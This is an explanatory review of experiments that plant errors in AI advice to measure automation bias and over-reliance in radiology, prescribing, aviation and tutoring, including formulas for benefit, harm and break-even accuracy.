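# Experiments that give people deliberately wrong or degraded AI advice

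## What planted errors and degraded tools are, and how such experiments run

Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong.

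These experiments control when a machine's advice is wrong in order to study how people use it. A planted error is a mistake that experimenters deliberately put into the advice. A degraded tool is an assistant that they have made less accurate overall, or one they chose because it is less accurate than an available alternative. Both methods are useful because a working AI system makes mistakes unpredictably, sometimes on cases where nobody is sure of the right answer, and a good system makes few of them. Experimenters who plant the mistakes know which advice is wrong, and they can show it to many people and count how many follow it. Following wrong advice is called over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is called under-reliance.

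### Four ways to make the advice wrong

The mammogram trial used single planted errors, in which experimenters falsify a fixed number of individual suggestions from a tool that is mostly right. Often the tool does not exist. In *Attitudes towards trusting artificial intelligence insights*, for example, 50 general practitioners judged skin lesions with the help of a fictitious AI tool that was sometimes wrong. Experimenters can also alter the output of a real system. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) lists how 18 studies introduced error into the advice. In one of them, Liu and colleagues injected plausible misinformation into a language model's replies while people solved quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips.

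A model with a systematic bias makes errors that follow a rule, such as over-diagnosing one disease in all older patients. An attentive user could work out the rule after a few cases and discount the advice where it applies, which isn't possible with scattered errors. A user who misses the rule repeats the same mistake across a group of patients. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) examined the related question of how an imperfect aid's error bias affected trust and dependence in a simulated drone collision-avoidance task.

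When experimenters lower a tool's overall accuracy, they compare whole sessions with better and worse assistants and focus less on how people respond to any one suggestion. They usually want to know how much effort and attention people maintain when the assistant is very good, fairly good or poor.

The remaining option is to use natural errors, which a real system made without anyone's intervention. Researchers run a model on many cases, pick some that it got wrong, and show those to participants. This avoids the objection that the errors are artificial. But a case the model gets wrong may also be hard for people, so poor performance on it could come from the case rather than the advice. Some studies skip the selection and let errors arise in use. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians read knee scans for ligament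 tears with and without AI. Accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4% with the AI, and the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to clinicians deferring to it.

These options overlap in practice, because a tool with planted errors in 30% of its answers is also a tool with 70% accuracy, and participants who notice the errors will treat it as one.

### The steps of a study

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) describes its procedure in enough detail to serve as a worked example. The participants were 120 medical students in the last two years of their degrees at Australian universities. They entered prescriptions for nine vignettes, written case descriptions that stand in for real patients.

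Experimenters start with cases whose right answers they know. In this study, a panel of hospital doctors and pharmacists advised on the vignettes, and a consultant physician reviewed them independently. Each vignette listed several medicines, exactly one of which was dangerous for that patient. A clinical pharmacist graded one of the nine dangers as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant. For the rest of each list, the panel chose only medicines that were unambiguously safe. The results depend on this preparation, because if a competent doctor could defend the supposedly wrong answer, a participant who accepts it has not made a mistake.

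The wrong advice has to be plausible. Lyell and colleagues built a simulated prescribing system that issued alerts as students entered each medicine. A false alert had the same form as a true one, a general warning followed by specific details, but the medicine was safe. In chatbot studies, the wrong answer is as fluent and confident as the right one.

Experimenters must also decide how many errors to plant, and where. Each student saw three vignettes without alerts, three with correct alerts and three with incorrect ones. Random allocation gave some students correct alerts for a given vignette, others incorrect alerts and the rest none, so differences between the vignettes could not explain the results. Each planted error yields another observation, but a tool that fails constantly is unrealistic, and participants may stop believing in it. The mammogram trial gave ten correct suggestions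 before any errors to establish the tool's credibility.

Experimenters also have to explain the task to participants. Lyell and colleagues told students that they were evaluating a system under development, whose alerts initial testing had shown to be "highly accurate, but occasionally have been incorrect". The alerts were wrong in half of the vignettes that had them. The researchers also told the students to double-check alerts against a drug reference built into the system, and to rely on the reference where the two disagreed. This instruction matters for interpreting the results, because students who followed a wrong alert could not say it was the best evidence they had.

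An experiment can simply record whether people accept the advice. In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 participants checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' emissions reports, and either accepted each figure or flagged it as incorrect. Some experimenters collect an answer both before and after the advice appears, to see whether people change their minds. Others show the advice from the start, as most real software does. The final answer still doesn't show how the person reached it. A participant who accepted a wrong answer may never have doubted it, or may have checked it and missed the error. Blanchard and colleagues separate scepticism (recognising that a reply may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect the decision). They find that nearly all the studies they reviewed measured reliance, while few measured scepticism directly.

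The last step is debriefing, in which the experimenters tell participants what was false and why. This matters more here than in most experiments because the cover story misled participants about a tool they might use again at work.

### What the answers are compared with

People also make mistakes without advice, so a count of wrong answers means little by itself. The most informative comparison is with an unassisted arm, a group or set of cases with no AI advice, because it shows how much correct advice helps and how much wrong advice hurts. A comparison with an error-free arm, in which the tool is present but contains no planted errors, is narrower. It isolates the effect of the errors, because both groups have the same screen, extra reading and interruptions.

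Neither of these shows whether it matters that the advice came from a machine. To test this, experimenters give another group the same wrong advice under a human colleague's name. Equal rates of following it would indicate ordinary deference to advice, while a higher rate for the machine suggests an effect particular to automation. Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, approached the problem another way. *Automation*, her final report to NASA on her group's experiments, describes written scenarios that stated how reliable the automated and traditional indicators were, so that a preference for the less reliable automated source would count as a bias.

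Participants in these studies can make two kinds of mistake. A commission error happens when someone acts on wrong advice, as when a student withholds a safe medicine because of a false alert. An omission error happens when someone misses a problem that the tool failed to flag. In *Black Box Warning*, Schwartz, Link and colleagues (2023) expected language models to lead doctors who treat infections to make both kinds. Their example of commission was starting HIV drugs too early in a patient who also has fungal meningitis, and one of their examples of omission was failing to ask about allergies.

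Omission errors are harder to interpret than commission errors when a study has no group working without the software. If a person misses a problem that the software didn't flag, the lack of a warning may have made them less watchful, or they might have missed it anyway.

Researchers commonly treat both mistakes as signs of automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own judgment. *Automation bias*, a systematic review centred on healthcare (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), defines it simply as the tendency to over-rely on automation. The term describes a pattern of behaviour without specifying its cause. Some people may stop checking the advice, but Lyell and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which some participants looked at all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice, an effect known as "looking but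 not seeing". Reminding these participants to check would presumably help little.

### Flight simulators

The method grew out of research on cockpit automation. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions. The experimenters set the share of malfunctions that the routine detected, which stayed constant at a high or low level for some participants and alternated every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people with the changing one. When monitoring was the only task, people detected malfunctions very efficiently and the routine's reliability made no difference.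 Participants seem to have been deciding, perhaps not consciously, where to direct their limited attention, more than trusting the machine blindly.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, included a group with no automation. All 80 students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges, and pressed buttons when a gauge reached its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always accurate. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a false instruction on another six.

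Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). The aided students also obeyed an average of 3.92 (about 65%) of the six false instructions, although their instruments showed that the instructions were wrong. Only one student obeyed none, and nearly a quarter obeyed all six. Overestimating the aid's reliability does not explain this, since students on average put it at about 81% when it was 94%. Those who saw the aid as taking over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

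According to the figures in Skitka's report, aided students scored higher than unaided students over all 100 events, with 88.7 correct responses against 83.7. On the 88 events where the aid worked properly, aided students responded correctly about 83 times and unaided students about 72 times. That gain of roughly 11 correct responses outweighed the roughly two lost on unannounced events and the four lost to false instructions. The 1999 paper's abstract states that participants without automation outperformed those with it, but this is true only of the events on which the aid failed.

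Professional pilots did no better when the planted error was a false engine-fire message. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that nearly all the pilots in one set of simulated flights shut down an engine in response. The same pilots said in a questionnaire afterwards that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire. Asking people how they would respond to a doubtful alarm is evidently a poor substitute for observing how they respond to one.

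Researchers also used planted errors to test remedies. In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka found that explaining the two kinds of error in advance reduced the average number of false instructions students followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six. Adding a second crew member, displaying the word "Verify" on the screen, and telling students in training that checking was compulsory made no difference, and none of the remedies reduced omission errors.

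### Prescribing software

Medical researchers adopted the design to study software that advises on prescriptions. For the doctoral thesis *Automation bias and prescribing decision support*, Goddard (2012) had 26 British general practitioners prescribe for 20 vignettes, first without advice and then with advice that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy rose from 50.4% to 58.3% with the advice. The doctors improved their answer in 13.1% of cases and switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 5.2%. The results appeared in a journal in 2014.

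The 5.2% figure is small partly because it is a share of all 520 cases, and only 156 of those came with wrong advice. If every harmful switch happened in those 156 cases, the rate there was about one in six. Many of the doctors' first answers were already wrong, so wrong advice could not turn them from right to wrong. Having to commit to an answer first may also have made the doctors less willing to change it.

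Lyell and colleagues showed the alerts during the task and had a true unassisted condition. Their error rates were far higher than Skitka's (see table).

| Mistake | No aid | Aid correct | Aid wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous medicine (Lyell and colleagues) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Withheld a safe medicine (Lyell and colleagues) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |
| Missed an event (Skitka) | 3% | not applicable | 41% |
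| Obeyed a false instruction (Skitka) | not possible | not applicable | 65% |

Students with no alerts (first column) already missed about half of the dangerous medicines, so the wrong alerts account for only 28.7 percentage points of the 77.8%. Wrong alerts raised the rate of withholding a safe medicine by 56.9 points, because students rarely did so without an alert. The paper's abstract also reports results as differences from the unassisted condition. Its text adds that correct alerts reduced errors by 58.8% and incorrect ones increased them by 86.6%. These figures are relative changes in the total number of prescribing errors, including slips unrelated to the alerts, not the share of students who were misled.

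Longer medicine lists and interruptions had no detectable effect on how often students made errors by relying on the software. Lyell and colleagues suspect their harder vignettes were not much harder than the easy ones. They also warn against applying the error rates to hospitals, since the students had little experience of prescribing and no patient was at risk.

The omission result is harder to interpret because, in every vignette with incorrect alerts, the software both failed to flag the dangerous medicine and raised a false alarm about a safe one. A student who had dealt with the false alarm may have assumed that the problem in that list was found and stopped looking. Some of the rise from 49.1% to 77.8% could therefore come from the false alarm rather than the missing alert. Skitka's experiment tested unannounced events separately from false instructions, and students still missed far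 more events with the aid than without it, so a missing alert alone can evidently cause errors. Separating the two effects in prescribing would require another condition, with the alert missing and no false alarm.

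## What wrong advice measures that a no-AI comparison cannot

The students in the prescribing experiment worked with no alerts, with correct alerts and with incorrect ones. Comparing the three conditions shows separately how much a tool's right answers help people and how much its wrong answers hurt them. An ordinary trial of a tool measures only the two effects combined.

For a given set of cases, let u be the percentage that people get right without advice, r the percentage they get right with correct advice, and w the percentage they get right with wrong advice. The benefit when right is B = r − u, and the harm when wrong is H = u − w. In the prescribing experiment, B was 40.8 percentage points and H was 28.7 for cases where the possible error was missing a dangerous medicine. For cases where the possible error was withholding a safe medicine, B was 2.1 points and H was 56.9.

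Now suppose that a tool is right on a proportion a of cases. Its users get ar + (1 − a)w of the cases right, and putting u + B for r and u − H for w turns this into u + aB − (1 − a)H. Compared with unaided work, the tool changes accuracy by

net effect = aB − (1 − a)H

This is zero when a = H / (B + H), the tool's break-even accuracy. For the prescribing students, the break-even accuracy was about 41% on missed dangers and 96% on withheld medicines. On these figures, alerts that were right 80% of the time would have prevented many dangerous prescriptions, but more patients would have gone without a medicine they needed than if there had been no alerts. Whether that trade is worth making depends on how bad each mistake is, which the formula leaves out because it weights all errors equally.

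### Two tools with the same trial result

A trial that compares average accuracy with and without a tool measures only the tool's net effect. Suppose two tools are each right 80% of the time.

| | B | H | Net effect at 80% accuracy | At 60% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool 1 | 5 | 20 | 0 | −5 | +3.75 |
| Tool 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | −1 | +0.75 |

A trial against an unassisted arm would show no effect for either tool. But people mostly ignore Tool 2, whereas with Tool 1 they gain 4 points from its right answers and lose 4 points from its wrong ones. If both tools move to a hospital with different scanners and their accuracy falls to 60%, Tool 1's users lose 5 points and Tool 2's users lose 1. In general, for each percentage point of accuracy that a tool loses, its users lose (B + H) / 100 points, which is 0.25 for Tool 1 and 0.05 for Tool 2. Recruiting more participants for the original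 trial would not have revealed this difference, because B and H cannot both be calculated from a single average.

The projection to 60% assumes that B and H stay the same as a changes, which will be false if people use a tool differently once its errors become frequent. It also assumes that the cases the tool gets wrong are no harder for people than the cases it gets right, which is often false for real tools.

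### Cases that are hard for everyone

The effect of wrong advice can't be estimated from the assisted group alone, by comparing people's accuracy where the AI was right with their accuracy where it was wrong, because the AI may make more errors on cases that people also find hard. Suppose that people working unaided get 90% of 80 easy cases right and 40% of 20 hard ones, and that the AI makes ten errors, all on hard cases. Readers who never look at its advice will get 76 of the 90 cases that the AI got right (72 easy and four hard), or 84%, but only 40% of the ten that it got wrong. This gap of 44 points comes entirely from the difficulty of the cases, though it looks like severe over-reliance.

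An AI's natural errors tend to fall on cases that people also get wrong without its advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgments, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. For cases where one person and the AI disagreed, they calculated how often a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, would choose correctly. The second person was right 71% of the time when the AI was right, but 47% when the AI was wrong.

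Researchers can fix this by scoring an unassisted arm on the same cases, separately for those the AI got right and wrong. In the imaginary example, the unassisted readers would also score 84% and 40%, so B and H would correctly come out at zero. Berger and colleagues' datasets include unaided judgments, and subtracting their estimates gives a B of about 5.5 points and an H of about 5.3. Since the AI was right 77% of the time, its advice raised accuracy by about 3 points overall.

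An experimenter can therefore measure H without planting errors. The net-effect formula still holds when the AI's errors fall on hard cases, provided that B comes from the cases the AI got right and H from the cases it got wrong. But projecting the result to another level of accuracy then becomes unsafe, because a worse model might start making mistakes on the easy cases, where people have up to 90 points of accuracy to lose instead of 40.

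### A tutoring study with natural errors

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a condition without AI can reveal. The researchers asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited through the website Prolific to judge whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective. They taught participants that effective praise credits the student's effort instead of just saying "good job". GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, supplied labels and explanations. GPT-4 made the mistakes itself, but the researchers selected the items so that four of every 20 labels were wrong. Each participant judged 20 items with each of five interfaces, one of which had no AI.

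The paper gives people's error rates on items GPT-4 got right and on items it got wrong, with and without its labels on screen. Subtracting these rates gives B and H, and using them in the formula gives a predicted net effect. This can be checked against the overall accuracy, which Chen and colleagues report separately.

| Group and interface | B | H | Predicted net effect | Reported net effect | Break-even accuracy |
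|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors, label only | 4.5 | 14.4 | +0.7 | +0.7 | 76% |
| Tutors, label and written reasoning | 9.5 | 23.4 | +2.9 | +3.0 | 71% |
| Prolific, label only | 8.9 | 21.9 | +2.7 | +2.8 | 71% |
| Prolific, label and written reasoning | 10.8 | 26.1 | +3.4 | +3.4 | 71% |

The bare label had almost no effect on the tutors' overall accuracy, but it lowered their accuracy by about 14 points on the items where it was wrong. Written reasoning increased both B and H, so people followed GPT-4 more when it was right and when it was wrong. Chen and colleagues found no significant effect of either kind of explanation on overall accuracy, as one would expect if a gain and a loss largely offset each other.

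The study also shows how misleading the assisted group's results would be on their own. Tutors who saw the label were right on 79.4% of the items that GPT-4 got right and 34.0% of those it got wrong, a gap of about 45 points. Without any label, the same tutors scored 74.9% and 48.4%. About 26 points of the gap therefore came from the items being harder, and about 19 came from the advice. The paper nonetheless counts every wrong answer on an item that GPT-4 got wrong as over-reliance. This gives an over-reliance rate of 66% with the label and 52% without it, even though tutors had no AI advice in the second case.

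### What planting adds

If natural errors and an unassisted arm can yield H, the most practical reason to plant errors is that an accurate tool makes too few of its own. GPT-4's real accuracy on the praise task was 88%. The researchers chose items that lowered it to 80%, but each person still saw only four wrong labels under each interface. A tool that is right 95% of the time makes two mistakes in 40 cases, so even if a thousand participants judged those cases, the estimate of H would depend on the peculiarities of two of them. Over-sampling a real model's mistakes helps if the researchers have enough cases to find them in.

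Even with over-sampling, a real model usually gives only one answer per case, so researchers cannot observe the effects of both right and wrong advice on the same case. An experimenter who writes the advice can show half the participants a correct suggestion for a given mammogram and the other half an incorrect one. B and H then refer to the same cases, so differences in case difficulty do not affect the comparison.

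Planting errors also lets researchers choose the kind of mistake. In the tutoring study, three of the four wrong labels were false negatives (effective praise labeled as ineffective) and one was a false positive, because the researchers followed the pattern of GPT-4's real errors. A study that compares missed problems with false alarms needs enough of each. The very different break-even accuracies for the two mistakes in the prescribing experiment suggest that this distinction matters.

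Chatbots add a difficulty because their advice depends on what the user types. Blanchard and colleagues discuss a study by Bean and colleagues in which members of the public used language models to work out what was wrong with a patient in a written scenario and what to do about it. The models did well on their own, but people using them did worse than the models and no better than people using their usual resources. Some users may have rejected good advice, but others may have received worse advice because they described the case badly. Comparing users who got good replies with users who got bad ones wouldn't separate these explanations, since people who write better descriptions may also be better at the task. Fixing the reply in advance removes this problem, but it also removes the conversation, which is a large part of how people use a chatbot.

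Planting errors creates its own problem for measuring H. If an experimenter placed errors at random among the 100 imaginary cases above, about four-fifths would land on easy cases that the real AI never got wrong. The resulting H would be a fair estimate of how much wrong advice can hurt on an average case, but it would poorly reflect the harm that this AI does.

### Why two arms are not enough

Some experiments compare an arm with planted errors to an error-free arm and have no unassisted arm. One such trial gave physicians ChatGPT diagnoses with or without inserted errors. On the cases where one arm received errors, participants in the error-free arm score u + B and participants in the planted-error arm score u − H, where u is the unassisted score, B is the benefit of correct advice and H is the harm from wrong advice. The difference between the arms is B + H, which does not depend on u.

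Suppose the difference is 25 points. B could be 20 and H 5, in which case the tool is worth using as long as it is right more than 20% of the time. Or B could be 5 and H 20, and the tool would do harm unless it is right more than 80% of the time. The sum determines how much accuracy users lose as the tool gets worse, but it doesn't determine whether they would have been better off without the tool. If only some cases carry planted errors and the experimenter averages over all of them, the difference shrinks to (B + H) times the share of cases with errors.

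Testing the same cases with no advice, correct advice and wrong advice solves the problem. Each participant can work under all three conditions on different cases, as the prescribing students did, so the experiment doesn't need three separate groups. Researchers can also ask each person for an answer before showing the advice, which gives an unaided score on every case but doubles the work for participants.

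### Counting who followed the advice

B and H describe how accuracy changes. To describe what people did with the advice, researchers usually measure over-reliance, the share of wrong advice that people followed, and under-reliance, the share of right advice that they rejected. A single rate of agreement with the AI is much less useful. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and a person who follows it two-thirds of the time. That person could score 100% by rejecting exactly the wrong third, or 33.3% by rejecting half of the right answers and accepting all of the wrong ones.

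Over- and under-reliance rates have their own weakness, which the tutors without labels have already illustrated. When someone gives the same wrong answer as the AI, they may have followed it or they may have thought so all along. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a way to tell these apart. Each person first answers alone, then sees the advice, then answers again. The analysis uses only the cases where the first answer and the advice differ in correctness:

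- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches to the right answer, out of all cases where they were wrong at first and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person keeps the right answer, out of all cases where they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

A person who uses advice perfectly scores 100% on both accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Someone who always follows the AI's advice scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse.

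This is now common practice, but researchers still use the older measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which asked for an answer before showing the advice. Thirteen reported over-reliance and ten reported relative AI reliance. When a person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer are all wrong, the older approach counts the case as over-reliance, while Schemmer and colleagues leave it out.

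Leaving out cases where the first answer and the advice agree is reasonable because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, nobody can infer reliance from them. But the measure then misses one kind of harm. Wrong advice that confirms a doctor's mistaken first impression could stop them from reconsidering it, as they might have done without the advice. A separate unassisted arm with the same opportunity to reconsider would detect this harm.

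### Discrimination and readiness to accept

A person can have a low over-reliance rate for two very different reasons. They may recognise wrong advice, or they may be unwilling to take advice of any sort. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise, separates the two. Berger and colleagues apply it to cases where a person's own answer differs from the AI's. The hit rate is the share of right advice that the person accepts in those cases, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong advice that they accept. Then

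d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The first quantity, d′, measures discrimination, and it is zero when people accept right and wrong advice equally often. The second, c, measures general reluctance. It is positive for people who tend to reject advice and negative for people who tend to accept it.

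The hit rate equals Schemmer and colleagues' relative AI reliance, and the false-alarm rate equals 100% minus relative self-reliance, so the two papers' results can be compared. The values of d′ and c below are approximate because they come from average rates.

| | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berger and colleagues, ten datasets | 34% | 20% | 0.43 | 0.63 |
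| Schemmer and colleagues, no explanation | 30% | 28% | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| Schemmer and colleagues, with explanation | 39% | 31% | 0.23 | 0.40 |

In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 200 people recruited online judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a real model. Half of them also saw which words had influenced the model. Those who saw no explanations switched to the AI's answer 30% of the time when it was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong, so they barely distinguished right advice from wrong. Schemmer and colleagues note that this group kept its correct answers 72% of the time when the advice was wrong, and interpret this as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. The similar switching rates suggest instead that people kept their correct answers because they seldom changed any answer. The explanations seem to have made people more willing to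 accept advice and somewhat better at choosing when to accept it, although the increase in accepted right advice was only borderline significant (p = 0.05).

Explanations do not always help people tell right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. According to the paper, these gains do not show that people got better at distinguishing right advice from wrong, because the effect on acceptance did not differ measurably between both kinds of advice. When most advice is right, people can increase appropriate reliance just by accepting more of it.

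The number of wrong suggestions each person sees also matters for d′. Someone who rejects all four wrong suggestions has a false-alarm rate of zero, and z of zero is minus infinity. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which used d′ to measure how well people told AI teammates from human ones, applies a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the number of trials. This would turn zero out of four into 0.5 out of five, or 10%. With so few trials, the correction strongly affects d′, so a study needs more wrong advice per person to measure individuals reliably.

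### From reliance back to benefit and harm

Berger and colleagues also give a formula for the accuracy of people with AI advice, on the simplifying assumptions that people never change an answer the AI agrees with and that the AI's errors are independent of theirs. Rearranged, and with u now written as a proportion, it gives

B = (1 − u) × hit rate

H = u × false-alarm rate

Right advice can only help people who would otherwise be wrong. The same false-alarm rate does more damage among experts than among beginners, because wrong advice can only hurt people who would otherwise be right, and experts are right more often.

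If people cannot tell right advice from wrong at all, the two rates are equal and break-even accuracy is exactly u, so they gain from a tool only if it is more accurate than they are. Accepting advice twice as often doubles both B and H and leaves the break-even point unchanged. The figures for Tools 1 and 2 are what we would see if people who are right 80% of the time accepted contrary advice at random, 25% of the time from Tool 1 and 5% of the time from Tool 2. To bring break-even accuracy below their own accuracy, people have to accept right advice more often than wrong advice.

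The same formulas show how much a net effect depends on the error rate the experimenters chose. The hotel-review model was right 86% of the time, but Schemmer and colleagues over-sampled its mistakes so that half of the advice was wrong. Among people who saw the advice without explanations, accuracy fell from 55.5% to 53.9%. The acceptance rates in that group imply a B of about 13 points and an H of about 16. If B and H stayed the same at the model's real accuracy, the advice would have raised people's accuracy by about 9 points instead of lowering it by 1.6.

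### When following wrong advice is reasonable

If a tool is right 90% of the time on cases like yours, and you have no strong view of your own and no particular reason to doubt its answer, accepting the answer is sensible. An experimenter will still record over-reliance in the one case in ten where the answer is wrong.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to the usual definition on these grounds in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They also point out that the definition can lead to contradictory diagnoses. When people with AI advice do worse than the AI alone, they seem to have followed the advice too little. Yet researchers often find that most of the individual mistakes came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people followed it too much.

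Their alternative starts with a reliance level, the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree. They compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case and the same two answers, and who knows how likely each answer is to be right. Over-reliance means following the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would, regardless of what happens on any single case. They divide the gap between the person's score and the ideal score into two parts. The reliance loss is how far the ideal score drops when the ideal decision-maker has to follow the AI exactly as often as the person did, but can still choose the best cases to do it on. The rest of the gap is the discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI on the wrong cases.

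Guo and colleagues applied this to an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from the American law-school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this accounted for very little of the lost score, nearly all of which was discrimination loss. Trusting the AI less across the board would therefore have barely raised participants' scores, though help seeing which answers were doubtful could have raised them a lot.

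A second reanalysis concerned predictions of rearrest. People who gave their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a smaller reliance loss than people who saw the AI's from the start, but a slightly larger discrimination loss. Asking for a first answer, which some studies do to measure reliance, may therefore change how often people follow advice without making them better at judging it.

The size of the discrimination loss depends on how much the ideal decision-maker is assumed to know. Every test question is different, so Guo and colleagues had no repeated cases to estimate from how likely each answer was to be right. In their main analysis, the ideal decision-maker in effect knows which answer is correct, which overstates what any real person could achieve. They report that their conclusions held when they grouped similar cases and used a less generous benchmark.

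Planting errors gives experimenters more control, because they can decide what evidence against the advice is available. Lyell and colleagues, for example, made such evidence available by giving their students a drug reference.

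## Radiologists shown false mammogram categories

Unlike the prescribing students, radiologists reading a mammogram cannot look up the answer. In the trial by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), the radiologists had the images, their training and a category they believed an AI had suggested.

The categories come from the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), a standard scale for reporting what a breast image shows. Category 1 means there is nothing to report, 2 is a benign finding, 3 is probably benign and usually leads to another scan within months, 4 is suspicious, and 5 is very likely cancer. Radiologists normally recommend a biopsy for categories 4 and 5, and use 0 when they need more images. Categories help doctors decide what to do next but are not diagnoses, according to the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair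 Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Some one-step errors matter more than others. *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence support system for breast cancer screening*, a study of AI in Chinese breast screening, counted categories 1 to 3 as benign and 4 and 5 as malignant, so moving a mammogram from 3 to 4 changes its classification from benign to malignant, while moving it from 1 to 2 leaves it benign.

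The software in the trial looked like a working product. Readers could load a mammogram, run an evaluation, and switch a heatmap of the result on and off. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. A reader who started with no opinion of the tool and recognised all ten as correct could reasonably estimate its accuracy at about 92%, using a standard rule that adds one success and one failure to the record. The tool was right on 38 of the 50 mammograms. Inexperienced readers gave the AI's accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten and their own skill two out of ten, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

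| Readers | Number | Average time reading mammograms | Correct when suggestion was right | Correct when suggestion was wrong | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 5 | 10.8 years | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

Even the very experienced readers rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The two less experienced groups had results similar to each other, perhaps because both were fairly new to mammography. According to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023), the moderately experienced readers had 5.4 years of experience on average but had spent only about a year of it on mammograms.

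A reader who gives a wrong rating has not always adopted the AI's category, since there are several wrong categories. Dratsch and colleagues also measured how strongly the false suggestions shifted ratings towards the suggested category. When that category was too high, this "degree of bias" averaged 4.0 for inexperienced readers, 2.4 for moderately experienced ones and 1.2 for very experienced ones. The score is presumably a total over several mammograms, since a single rating between 1 and 5 can shift by at most four categories. Ratings that are too high lead to unnecessary follow-up and biopsies, while ratings that are too low can delay cancer treatment.

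### How much of the fall came from the wrong suggestions

The radiologists never rated mammograms without the AI, a limitation that Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged. The 59.9-point fall among inexperienced readers is therefore B + H, and how it divides between benefit and harm depends on how well they would have done alone:

| Assumed accuracy without AI | B | H | Break-even accuracy of the tool |
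|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 49.7 | 10.2 | 17% |
| 50% | 29.7 | 30.2 | 50% |
| 70% | 9.7 | 50.2 | 84% |

The tool was right on 28 of the last 40 mammograms, so inexperienced readers rated about 62% of that set correctly overall. With five months' experience of mammography, they might have scored lower alone, and in that case even this deliberately faulty tool made them more accurate on average. All three groups scored about 80% when the tool's suggestion was right, which suggests that right suggestions raised the inexperienced readers to the experts' level and that B was large for them.

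The comparison between beginners and experts is uncertain for the same reason. Dratsch told RSNA that the AI's errors hurt highly experienced radiologists less than their junior colleagues. But if inexperienced readers are right 50% of the time alone and very experienced readers 75%, wrong suggestions would lower accuracy by almost the same amount, 30.2 percentage points for the beginners and 29.5 for the experts. The experts' accuracy would then fall less between right and wrong suggestions because they had less to gain from the right ones.

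The trial also can't show that readers deferred to the suggestions because they came from a machine. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert.

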